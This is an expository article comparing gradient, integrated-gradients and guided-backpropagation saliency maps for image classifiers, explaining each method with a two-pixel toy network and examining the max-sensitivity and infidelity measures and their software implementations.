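# Gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation compared on sensitivity and infidelity across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

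## The three saliency methods and how each computes its map

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which use an image's pixel values to compute a number for each class, called the class score, and choose the class with the highest score. This calculation can involve millions of learned weights, so a person can learn very little from reading them about why the network labelled a particular photograph "fireboat". A saliency map attempts to explain the result by giving each pixel a number that is supposed to reflect how much that pixel mattered to the score of the class in question. People usually view the map as a heatmap.

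In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the number of methods for computing such a map in the dozens, and two methods often give noticeably different maps for the same prediction. It is hard to choose between them because nobody has the correct map to compare with. If a map highlights the grass around a sheep, it may be wrong, or it may accurately show that the network relies on grass. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that people judging by eye prefer maps that match their own expectations, so they may mark down the map that better reflects an odd network.

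In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) evaluated saliency maps with two numerical measures instead of by eye. One measures robustness, meaning how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. The other measures faithfulness, meaning how accurately the map reflects what the model does. The methods they scored included three old and widely used ones: the plain gradient (Grad), integrated gradients (IG) and guided backpropagation (GBP). Which of these gives the most stable map, and which gives the map most faithful to the model, depends in good part on how each method treats one small component of the network, the ReLU.

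The scores cover three standard image datasets of very different difficulty. MNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, white on black, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour images, also in ten classes, including birds, frogs and trucks. The version of ImageNet that researchers normally use has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, so networks commonly take a 224 × 224 colour crop. Counting each colour channel separately, a classifier receives 784 numbers for an MNIST digit, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet crop. A saliency method therefore has to assign values to nearly 200 times as many inputs on ImageNet as on MNIST.

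### ReLUs and backpropagation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and passes the result z through a nonlinear function. In the networks that matter here this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit with positive z is on, and a unit with negative z is off and contributes nothing. While no unit switches on or off, the class score is a linear function of the pixels. When a unit switches, the slope jumps. Most of the disagreement between the three methods comes from these jumps.

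A toy network with two pixels and two ReLUs is enough to show it:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The two units are A = ReLU(x₁) and B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so f = 2A − B. Unit A is evidence for the class and unit B is evidence against it. When both pixels are fully bright, (1, 1), A and B both equal 1 and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. For a black image, (0, 0), both units are 0 and so is the score. Together the two pixels raise the score by 1, and a saliency method has to divide that increase between them.

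All three methods rely on backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. It computes derivatives, which measure how fast the score would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. The calculation starts at the score and carries a backward signal towards the pixels. It multiplies the signal by the weight of each connection and adds the signals where several connections meet. Under the ordinary rule of calculus, a ReLU passes the signal unchanged if the unit is on and sets it to zero if the unit is off. One backward pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, so gradient methods take little compute even for an image with 150,000 inputs.

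### Grad: the slope at the image

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the plain gradient as a saliency map for large image classifiers. They started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a linear function of the image, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight would show how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image x a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives:

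Gradᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient method assigns each pixel i the value ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the score of the class of interest. This takes one forward pass, to find which ReLUs are on, and one backward pass. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

In the toy network at (1, 1), the backward signal is 2 at A and −1 at B. Both units are on, so both signals pass. Pixel 1 feeds both units, so it receives 2 − 1 = 1. Pixel 2 feeds only B, so it receives −1, and Grad's map is (1, −1).

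Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each derivative, which discards its sign, and for colour images kept the largest value across the three channels. Discarding the signs suits a heatmap but merges evidence for the class with evidence against it, so Ancona and colleagues left such maps out of their comparison. Yeh and colleagues keep the signs in their definition of the gradient explanation because their measure of faithfulness depends on how well a map predicts both the direction and the size of a change in score.

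Simonyan and colleagues provided early evidence that the gradient carries real information. They used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network trained only on class labels. They seeded a segmentation algorithm with the most salient pixels and drew a box around the result. The boxes had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the fully supervised winner. This is respectable for one backward pass, but finding the object is a different task from finding the pixels that the network relied on, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

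Grad's weakness is that it depends only on the slope at the image itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-pixel example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Grad assigns the pixel no importance, even though the pixel is the only reason the score is 1 and not 0. This is called saturation, and it can happen wherever a feature already contributes all it can to a network's output, so that small changes to the feature make no difference.

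### IG: the average slope on the way from a black image

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients (IG) as a remedy. IG averages the gradient over a series of images leading from a baseline image to the real one, rather than taking it at a single point. The baseline represents the absence of information. For pictures it is usually all zeros, which is a black image, and Yeh and colleagues used zeros throughout. With a black baseline, the picture gradually brightens along the series. A tenth of the way along, the network receives the picture at a tenth of its brightness, and at the end it receives the picture itself.

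Write x for the image, x′ for the baseline, and α for the fraction of the way travelled. Then

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope for pixel i along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value between those two points. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is therefore 0.5 and the change is 2, so IG assigns the pixel 1, while Grad assigns it 0.

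In the toy network, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with both pixels equal to α. Unit A is on all the way. Unit B receives 2α − 1, so it is off for the first half of the path and on for the second. The gradient is (2, 0) on the first half and (1, −1) on the second, which averages to (1.5, −0.5). Each pixel changes by 1 along the path, so multiplying the average by that change gives the same values for the final map.

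These two numbers add up to 1, which is the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. That is no accident. IG always has this property, which goes by the name of completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

To prove completeness, let g(α) be the score at the point a fraction α along the path. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over pixels of each pixel's slope times its total change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the same integral equals g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The proof still holds with the corners where ReLUs switch, because the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Completeness means that a pixel with the value 0.3 accounts for 0.3 points of the score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says the property "grounds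 the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of a map.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. A path that brightens pixel 1 and then pixel 2 would split the same score as (2, −1), while the opposite order would give (1, 0), and both add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal values to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values in image and baseline. Later papers derive the same formula from other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey accept these results but note that each fixes the type of method and the path in advance. IG is therefore a natural choice among path methods, but it still depends on assumptions.

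The baseline is the assumption that matters most in practice. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each input one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives everything to the second input, because the first doesn't change. Both answers are valid because each explains the difference from its own baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They consider a black image suitable for object recognition, though they concede that an image of pure noise would also qualify. However, real objects can be black, and IG gives a black pixel nothing because it is identical to the baseline, however much the network depends on that pixel being dark.

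The standard way to approximate the integral is to average the gradients at m evenly spaced points on the path, which takes m backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, although they needed 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation system. Sarpong and Commey also give 20 to 300 as typical in 2026. Yeh and colleagues do not report how many they used. Completeness provides a check that takes little extra computation, because a map that does not add up to the score difference needs more steps. In the toy network, five steps at α = 0.2, 0.4 and so on give (1.4, −0.6), which totals 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps the total is 0.96. A single step, at the image itself, gives (1, −1), the same map as Grad.

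### GBP: a backward pass without the negative signals

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced GBP in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper mainly about whether image classifiers need pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network by, for instance, keeping only the largest value in each small patch. They found that convolutional layers alone did as well, and then wanted to visualize what their network had learned. An existing technique, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, failed to give sharp images for the higher layers of a network without pooling, so they modified it to create GBP.

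Guided backpropagation changes only the backward rule at each ReLU. Let R be the backward signal reaching a ReLU from the layer above, and z the ReLU's input on the forward pass.

- Ordinary backpropagation passes R if z > 0, and zero otherwise.
- The deconvnet ignores z. It passes R if R > 0, and zero otherwise.
- GBP passes R only if z > 0 and R > 0, and zero otherwise.

Otherwise, GBP works like Grad and takes the same amount of compute. A forward pass records which units are on, then one backward pass runs from the class score to the pixels. A negative R at a unit means that more activity in that unit would lower the score, and GBP removes every such signal at every layer. The finished map can still contain negative values, because the backward pass applies the weights between the first ReLUs and the pixels after the last removal step.

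In the toy network, unit A receives the signal 2, which GBP passes because the unit is on and the signal is positive. Unit B receives −1. Grad passed this signal to both pixels because the unit is on, but GBP discards it because it is negative. GBP therefore assigns 2 to pixel 1 and 0 to pixel 2. This map is the exact gradient of a different network, 2·ReLU(x₁), which lacks unit B. In the original network, brightening pixel 2 from 1 to 1.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, but GBP's map does not show this effect.

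Sundararajan and colleagues published a similar case, a small network whose output falls steadily over a certain range as its second input grows. GBP gives that input zero everywhere, again because a negative signal arrives at a ReLU.

GBP can also produce different maps for networks that compute the same function. For positive x, ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are the same function, with slope 1. Grad gives 1 for both, but GBP gives 1 for the first and 2 for the second because it discards the signal through the subtracted unit. GBP therefore lacks implementation invariance, which Grad and IG both have. It also assumes the network uses ReLUs, and Ancona and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they wanted methods that work on any architecture.

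Springenberg and colleagues state that guided backpropagation (GBP) does not compute a true gradient. They argued for it by showing that its pictures looked much cleaner than the deconvnet's. That may be enough for showing which image patterns excite a unit, but explaining why a classifier gave a particular score requires other evidence. When researchers later replaced the network's weights with random ones, they got similar-looking GBP maps, which has made people suspicious of the method as an explanation.

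### Three maps of the same score

For the image (1, 1), Grad gives (1, −1), IG gives (1.5, −0.5) and GBP gives (2, 0). These maps sum to 0, 1 and 2, so only IG matches the true score difference of 1. That match isn't enough to show that IG's map is right. Another test is to black out pixels and compare the drop in the network's score with the drop each map implies, which is the sum of its values for those pixels.

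| Pixels blacked out | Actual loss of score | Grad | IG | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The loss for pixel 2 is negative because removing that pixel alone raises the score from 1 to 2. Grad correctly predicts the loss from removing each pixel alone but not from removing both, while IG is correct only for removing both. No pair of numbers could get all three rows right, because the single losses add up to 0 and the joint loss is 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they study, including IG, predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only where the model behaves linearly. One number per pixel cannot record how pixels interact, so whether Grad or IG is judged more faithful depends on which changes to the image the tester tries.

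GBP is wrong in every row here, but we can infer little from a two-unit network about how large the discarded signals are in a real classifier, or whether they partly cancel. In a network with no ReLUs, the slope would be the same everywhere and GBP would have nothing to filter, so all three maps would use the same gradients.

Grad and GBP need one backward pass per image. IG needs one per step, so with 50 steps it takes 50 times as much computation. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps over many noisy copies of the image, multiplies the number of passes for any of these methods by the number of copies.

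### Raw and multiplied maps

Each of the three methods has a raw version and a multiplied version. The raw map is the slope, or whatever the method uses in place of a slope. The multiplied map is the raw map times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between image and baseline at each pixel. The formula for IG includes this factor and the formula for Grad does not, but one can remove it from IG, which leaves the average slope, or add it to Grad or GBP. With a black baseline, multiplied Grad is gradient times input. The two versions are identical in the toy example because both pixels change by exactly 1.

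Ancona and colleagues call the raw map local and the multiplied map global, and they explain the difference with an investment example. Suppose that capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The raw map is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second investment. Now suppose that somebody has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. With a baseline of nothing invested, the multiplied map is ($105,000, $10,000), so the first investment accounts for most of the final $115,000. The two maps rank the investments differently, but both are correct, because the raw map measures how the output would change if the input changed a little, while the multiplied map measures how much each part of the actual input contributed.

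Likewise, a multiplied image map is zero wherever the picture is black, which is most of an MNIST image, while a raw map can have large values there. Yeh and colleagues show a raw map, from a method of their own, that highlights the empty area above a handwritten 6, where extra brightness would raise the score. Multiplying by the image would have erased that highlight. Multiplied maps also tend to look sharper because they contain the picture as a factor, and Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from the picture alone.

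Raw and multiplied maps also have different units. A raw value is score per unit of brightness, while a multiplied value is an amount of score. Only the multiplied version of IG satisfies completeness as a plain sum. Simonyan and colleagues published Grad as a raw map, and Sundararajan and colleagues published IG as a multiplied one, so comparing the two as published would mix the effect of averaging the slope with the effect of multiplying by the image.

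Yeh and colleagues therefore compare maps only within each type, raw or multiplied. They report multiplied maps for all three datasets but raw maps only for MNIST, arguing that the response to a small change in a pixel makes more sense for a greyscale image, where the pixel can only get brighter or darker, than for a colour image.

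## Max-sensitivity, the measure of robustness

Two images that look the same to a person and get the same label from a classifier should have similar saliency maps. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses the saliency map of a tissue image to decide where to take a biopsy. If a visually identical image, also classified as malignant, has a map that highlights a different part of the tissue, the doctor has little reason to trust either map.

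Yeh and colleagues measure this kind of robustness with max-sensitivity, the largest change in a map that any small change to the image can cause. Write Φ(x) for the map of image x, and r for the radius of the neighbourhood around x. Then

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for the size of a difference, which may be measured differently for images and for maps. A lower max-sensitivity means a more robust map.

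### Why not a Lipschitz constant

An older approach divides the change in the map by the change in the image. A map is locally Lipschitz if this ratio stays below some constant near the image, and the smallest such constant can serve as a robustness score. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) was an early paper to use this idea. One of its experiments added slight Gaussian noise to MNIST digits. The network's class probability barely changed, but the maps from every method tested changed considerably. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image and assigns importance to whole patches rather than pixels, was the worst affected.

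The ratio can grow without limit for gradients of ReLU networks, because these gradients jump. In the example network, 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), Grad's map is (1, −1) where the two pixels sum to more than 1 and (2, 0) where they sum to less. After scaling both maps to length 1, the jump between them has size 0.77. The image (0.55, 0.55) is 0.071 from the line where the pixels sum to 1, so the ratio is about 11. It is about 108 at (0.505, 0.505) and about 1,080 at (0.5005, 0.5005), although the jump is the same size. Max-sensitivity with a radius of 0.1 per pixel is 0.77 for all three images. Yeh and colleagues point out that max-sensitivity is finite whenever the map's values are bounded.

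The derivative of the map would not measure robustness either. Grad's map is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero at almost every image, even those very close to a jump.

The disadvantage of max-sensitivity is that its value depends on the radius, so scores for different radii are not comparable. With a radius of 0.02 per pixel, for example, no point in the neighbourhood of (0.55, 0.55) lies across the line, and Grad's score there falls from 0.77 to 0.

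### Two unrelated uses of the word "sensitivity"

The *attribution algorithms* documentation page for Captum, an open-source library of saliency methods, lists sensitivity as one of two fundamental axioms behind IG. The axiom requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and get different scores, the map must give that pixel a nonzero value, which has nothing to do with noise. Grad violates the axiom when a pixel saturates. This kind of sensitivity is desirable in a method, whereas a high max-sensitivity is a weakness.

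Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, is a test of faithfulness. The tester picks many sets of n pixels, adds up the map's values over each set, and checks how well these sums correlate with the changes in the network's output when those pixels are removed. The evaluation library Quantus lists Sensitivity-n under faithfulness and max-sensitivity under robustness. A good Sensitivity-n result is a high correlation, whereas max-sensitivity measures a distance that should be low.

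### The 2019 estimate and how to read it

Nobody can compute the map of every image in a neighbourhood, so Yeh and colleagues used a random sample. For each test image, they computed the map and scaled it to unit length, so that the squares of its values add up to 1. They then drew 50 random images that differed from the original by at most 0.1 at any pixel, which is a distance of at most 0.1 in the L-infinity norm. They computed and scaled the map of each random image, measured its straight-line (L2) distance from the original map, and kept the largest of the 50 distances. The published score is the average of this largest distance over 50 test images.

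Without the scaling, dividing all of a method's values by ten would improve its score tenfold. But scaling also hides some real changes. If noise doubles every value in a map, the scaled map stays the same and the score is zero.

Unit length makes the scores easy to interpret. If u and v are two maps of length 1 and θ is the angle between them, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so a distance s means a cosine of 1 − s²/2. Identical maps have distance 0 and cosine 1. The largest possible distance is 2, between a map and its exact negative. Two unrelated maps with thousands of pixels have a cosine near 0, and therefore a distance of about 1.41. Multiplied Grad maps scored 0.56 on MNIST, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.84, and 1.15 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to about 0.34. On CIFAR-10, then, the most different of the 50 maps typically had only a weak resemblance to the original. These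 conversions are slightly generous, because the cosine for an average distance is at least as high as the average of the cosines.

They also assume that the study followed its stated procedure throughout, which is not certain. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues compare an ordinary MNIST network with one trained to resist adversarial images. On the ordinary network, Grad scores 2.32, IG 2.05 and GBP 2.36. Two maps of unit length cannot be more than 2 apart, so these scores must come from some other scaling. All the scores in the main results are below 1.41, which fits the stated procedure but does not prove that they used it.

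### A robust map can still be wrong

In the example network at (0.55, 0.55), with a radius of 0.1 per pixel, the exact max-sensitivity of each method is easy to find.

- Grad scores 0.77, because the neighbourhood includes points on both sides of the line where its map jumps.
- IG scores 0.08. Its average slope at the image is (1.91, −0.09), and the most different map in the neighbourhood is (1.77, −0.23), at (0.65, 0.65). The jump affects only the last part of IG's path from black, so its map changes gradually.
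- GBP scores 0. It gives (2, 0) everywhere in the neighbourhood.

Multiplying the maps by the image leaves all three scores the same.

GBP has the perfect score only because it ignores the unit that switches. Grad gets the worst score even though it gives the correct slope on both sides of the line, because the slope really does change. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the gradient on these grounds. They argue that when a small perturbation changes a gradient map, each map may correctly describe the network at its own image, in which case the fragility is a property of the network.

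Yeh and colleagues note that a method returning the same map for every image achieves optimal max-sensitivity, even though the map contains no information about the network. They therefore count lower max-sensitivity as an improvement only if the map remains at least as faithful.

High sensitivity can still be evidence against a map. A map implies predictions of how much the network's output would change if certain pixels changed. Yeh and colleagues prove that if these predictions vary much more across a neighbourhood than the output does, some of them must be badly wrong. What matters is therefore how unstable the map is relative to the network, which max-sensitivity does not measure because its definition does not include the output. According to *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025), methods for evaluating maps still typically test a single property, such as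 robustness or fidelity.

### Random draws and the worst case

With only two pixels, 50 random draws are plenty. An eighth of the neighbourhood of (0.55, 0.55) lies across the line, so the chance that all 50 draws miss that part is about 0.1%. Because of the same fraction, Grad's average sensitivity, which takes the mean distance instead of the largest, is 0.77 divided by 8, or about 0.10.

Random draws fall far short of the worst case on real images, which have thousands of inputs. Suppose a ReLU sums all d inputs of an image with equal weights. Darkening every input by 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.1 × d, which is 307 for a CIFAR-10 image. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(d/3), or 3.2, and the largest drop in 50 draws is typically about 7. Random draws thus achieve about 2% of the possible shift on CIFAR-10,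 about 5% on MNIST and 0.3% on ImageNet. The gap is smaller for units that take input from only a small patch, such as those in early layers. Still, the 2019 figures are lower bounds on the true maximum, and they probably measure sensitivity to ordinary noise better than worst-case sensitivity.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared random noise with a deliberate search on 512 ImageNet photographs. Each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, about a third of the 2019 radius if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The search took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the new map and the original, and kept only images that the network still labelled correctly. Since the derivative of a ReLU network's gradient is zero almost everywhere, they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search and then tested the result on the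 original network.

Even random noise of the same size left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after, for Grad, IG and DeepLIFT. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels would overlap by about 2%, and the maps usually kept their broad shape. The searched changes did far more damage, with some moving the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 maps harder to change than ImageNet maps, which they attribute to the smaller number of inputs.

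A search can even produce a map of the attacker's choice. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took pairs of ImageNet images and altered one until its map resembled the map of the other. In one example, a photograph of a dog ended up with the map of a cat. Their procedure minimises

‖Φ(y) − target map‖² + γ ‖f(y) − f(x)‖²

where f is now the network's whole output, not just the score of one class. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance. They ran it on 100 images for each of six methods, including Grad, IG and GBP. Every image kept its label, the median change in the output was around 0.001, and the alterations were hardly visible. So GBP's perfect score in the two-pixel example does not carry over to a real network.

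Dombrowski and colleagues explain this vulnerability by the curvature of the network. The images that get the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the score stays fixed. To bound this effect, they replace each ReLU with the smooth function softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. They prove that the change in the unit-length gradient between two points on the surface is at most β × C × d, where d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. For a ReLU, β is infinite and the bound is useless, for the same reason that the Lipschitz ratio has no limit.

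Random draws and worst cases can rank methods differently, because a method may be stable under random noise but not under a targeted change. For Grad and IG, the two kinds of test agree. Ghorbani and colleagues, who did not test GBP, found IG the hardest of their three methods to attack on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and IG also had the lowest max-sensitivity of the three unsmoothed methods in 2019.

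### Max-sensitivity in software

Several libraries offer a function for max-sensitivity or something close to it, but their formulas differ enough that the same map can get quite different scores. Captum computes the distance between the two unscaled maps and divides it by the length of the original map only. The score therefore has no upper limit, and it can exceed 2 if noise makes the map much longer. This could account for the values above 2 in the 2019 appendix, though Yeh and colleagues do not describe such a calculation. The score also depends on which of the two images is treated as the original. The library attribench divides each map by its largest absolute value before measuring the distance. A map with large values at many pixels is then much longer than one with a few bright spots, so the range of possible scores grows with the size of the image. The library beexai divides the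 distance between maps by the length of the noise and multiplies by 100, which brings back the Lipschitz ratio that max-sensitivity was meant to replace.

These formulas give the following scores for raw Grad maps in the example network at two images on opposite sides of the line, taking the worst case over changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

| Definition | Score at (0.55, 0.55) | Score at (0.45, 0.45) | Upper limit |
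|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, as stated | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Captum | 1.00 | 0.71 | None |
| attribench | 1.00 | 1.00 | Rises with number of pixels |
| beexai | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | None |

Captum's default settings also differ. It draws 10 random images within 0.02 per pixel, and both numbers are a fifth of the 2019 values. At that radius, Grad would score 0 for both images in the table.

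By default, Quantus draws 200 images with a noise setting of 0.2 and divides one norm by another. Its documentation does not specify what the denominator measures. It is also inconsistent about whether the function scales the maps by default, since scaling is off in the function's signature but on in the parameter's description. One example, in Quantus' *Getting Started*, uses 10 draws and a bound of 0.2. Another, in its *Tutorial Getting Started*, uses 10 draws and a bound of 0.1, scales the maps and takes absolute values. Taking absolute values makes a map and its negative identical, so a complete reversal of the evidence would score 0 instead of 2.

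Unlike the 2019 procedure, Quantus can discard a score if the noise changes the network's prediction. This is useful because one would expect the map to change with the prediction. The option is off by default.

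## Infidelity, the measure of faithfulness

A method that returned the same map for every image would have perfect max-sensitivity, so Yeh and colleagues needed a second measure, infidelity, that depends on the network's output. The tester changes the image, uses the map to predict how much the class score will fall, and runs the network on the changed image to measure the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls over many such changes, so a lower value means a more faithful map.

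Let I be the perturbation, meaning the amount subtracted from each pixel, so that the network receives x − I instead of x. Then

infidelity(x) = E[(I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where E is the average over random choices of I. The term f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual loss of score, or b for short. The term I·Φ(x) is the predicted loss, a. To get it, the tester multiplies each pixel's map value by the amount subtracted from that pixel and adds up the products. This is the calculation for a raw map. A multiplied map already includes the change in brightness, so a tester who blanks a set of pixels simply adds up the map's values over that set.

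Completeness is a special case, because it requires the prediction to be right for one change, from the image to the baseline. Sensitivity-n extends the test to many sets of pixels but uses a correlation. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error, partly because it is easier to minimise, and allowed any random perturbation. Squaring makes an error of 2 points count as much as a hundred errors of 0.2, so a few perturbations that change the score a lot can decide the result.

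*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) distinguishes three ways to read a map: as a prediction of how the score will change, as a ranking of the inputs by importance, or as a selection of the few inputs that matter most. Infidelity tests only the first, so a map that ranks every pixel correctly but exaggerates the gaps between them can still have high infidelity.

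### Noisy baselines and blanked squares

The tester must specify how to choose the perturbation I before an infidelity score has any meaning. Yeh and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation in their main experiments.

For raw maps, which they scored only on MNIST, Yeh and colleagues used a noisy baseline. They replaced the whole digit with a black image plus Gaussian noise, so the perturbation is I = x − (x′ + ε), where x is the original image, x′ is the black baseline and ε is the noise. Only the noise differs between draws. They describe this as a robust variant of completeness, since ordinary completeness uses a single fixed baseline without noise.

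For multiplied maps, the study blanked a square at a random position. It argues that blanking scattered pixels removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. Trying every possible set of pixels would also be impossible for a large image. The squares were 1 to 10 pixels wide on MNIST, 1 to 15 on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 30 on ImageNet. The largest square covers 13% of an MNIST image and 22% of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 1.8% of a 224 × 224 ImageNet crop. For both kinds of perturbation, the study drew 1,000 samples per image and averaged the results over 50 images.

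Both tests treat black as the absence of information. A black square over a black part of the picture changes nothing, so the actual drop in score is zero, even if the network relies on that part being dark. A photograph with a black square in it is also unlike most of a classifier's training images. Shanklin and colleagues note that such unfamiliar inputs can affect the evaluation, because part of the change in score may come from the square itself rather than from the loss of what it covers.

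### The map that minimises infidelity

For a given image and a given kind of perturbation, finding the best possible map is a least-squares problem. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(I·Φ − b)²] = ΦᵀMΦ − 2Φᵀv + E[b²], with M = E[I Iᵀ] and v = E[I b]

M is a matrix with one row and one column per pixel, and it records how strongly each pair of pixels changes together. The vector v holds, for each pixel, the average of its change times the loss of score. Setting the derivative with respect to Φ to zero gives MΦ = v. If M has an inverse, the unique best map is

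Φ* = M⁻¹v

This is the formula for linear regression without an intercept. The perturbations are the predictors, the drops in score are the outcomes, and the map's values are the coefficients.

Yeh and colleagues rewrite the formula by replacing b with I·IG(x, I), which is equal to it by completeness. Here IG(x, I) is the average slope between x − I and x. They describe the best map as a combination of IG and a smoothing step like SmoothGrad's, but note that any complete map could take IG's place. The tester can also compute Φ* without gradients, by running the network on perturbed images.

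The computation is still heavy because M would have about 2.5 billion entries for a 224 × 224 ImageNet crop. Yeh and colleagues therefore grouped the pixels into 2 × 2 blocks. They used 20,000 sampled perturbations to estimate each best map.

The same algebra shows what infidelity measures for every other map:

infidelity(Φ) = infidelity(Φ*) + (Φ − Φ*)ᵀM(Φ − Φ*)

The first term is the error that no map can avoid, so it is the same for all methods. The second term is the distance from the best map, weighted by M. The choice of perturbation therefore determines the best map, and infidelity ranks the methods by how close their maps are to it.

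### Each perturbation has its own best map

Yeh and colleagues work out the target for several simple perturbations.

| Perturbation | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one pixel at a time | Grad (raw map) |
| One pixel at a time set to black | Occlusion (multiplied map) |
| The whole image replaced by the baseline | Any complete multiplied map, such as IG |
| Random sets of pixels set to black, with Shapley weights | The Shapley value (multiplied map) |

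The first row follows from the definition of a derivative. For larger perturbations, Grad's error depends on how curved the network is. If the curvature is at most L, Yeh and colleagues prove that Grad's infidelity is at most L²/2 times the average fourth power of the perturbation's size. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as perturbations grow, and it does not cover ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly.

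Occlusion assigns each pixel the drop in score from blanking that pixel alone, so it is the best map for that test by construction. The third row has only one perturbation, which gives one equation for thousands of unknown values, so M has no inverse. Every complete map then scores zero, the best possible infidelity, however it divides the total among the pixels.

A pixel's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the change in the score when that pixel is added to a black image, averaged over all possible orders of adding the pixels one by one. The weights in the last row grow without limit as the blanked set approaches the whole image, so the best map must satisfy completeness exactly. Yeh and colleagues also measured infidelity with this perturbation, and SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, had the lowest score, as the theory predicts. GBP is not the target of any of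 these tests.

The example network, 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how much infidelity depends on the perturbation. At (1, 1), Grad's map is (1, −1), IG's is (1.5, −0.5) and GBP's is (2, 0). Blanking pixel 1 lowers the output by 1, blanking pixel 2 raises it by 1, and blanking both lowers it by 1.

Suppose the tester blanks one pixel at a time. Grad predicts both losses exactly, so its infidelity is 0. IG is wrong by 0.5 each time, so its infidelity is 0.25. GBP is wrong by 1 each time, so its infidelity is 1. Now suppose the tester also blanks both pixels together and gives all three changes equal weight. Grad predicts a joint loss of 0 instead of 1, which raises its infidelity to 1/3. IG predicts the joint loss exactly, so its infidelity falls to 1/6. GBP is wrong by 1 again, so its infidelity stays at 1. IG now has a lower infidelity than Grad, although the network and the maps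 have not changed.

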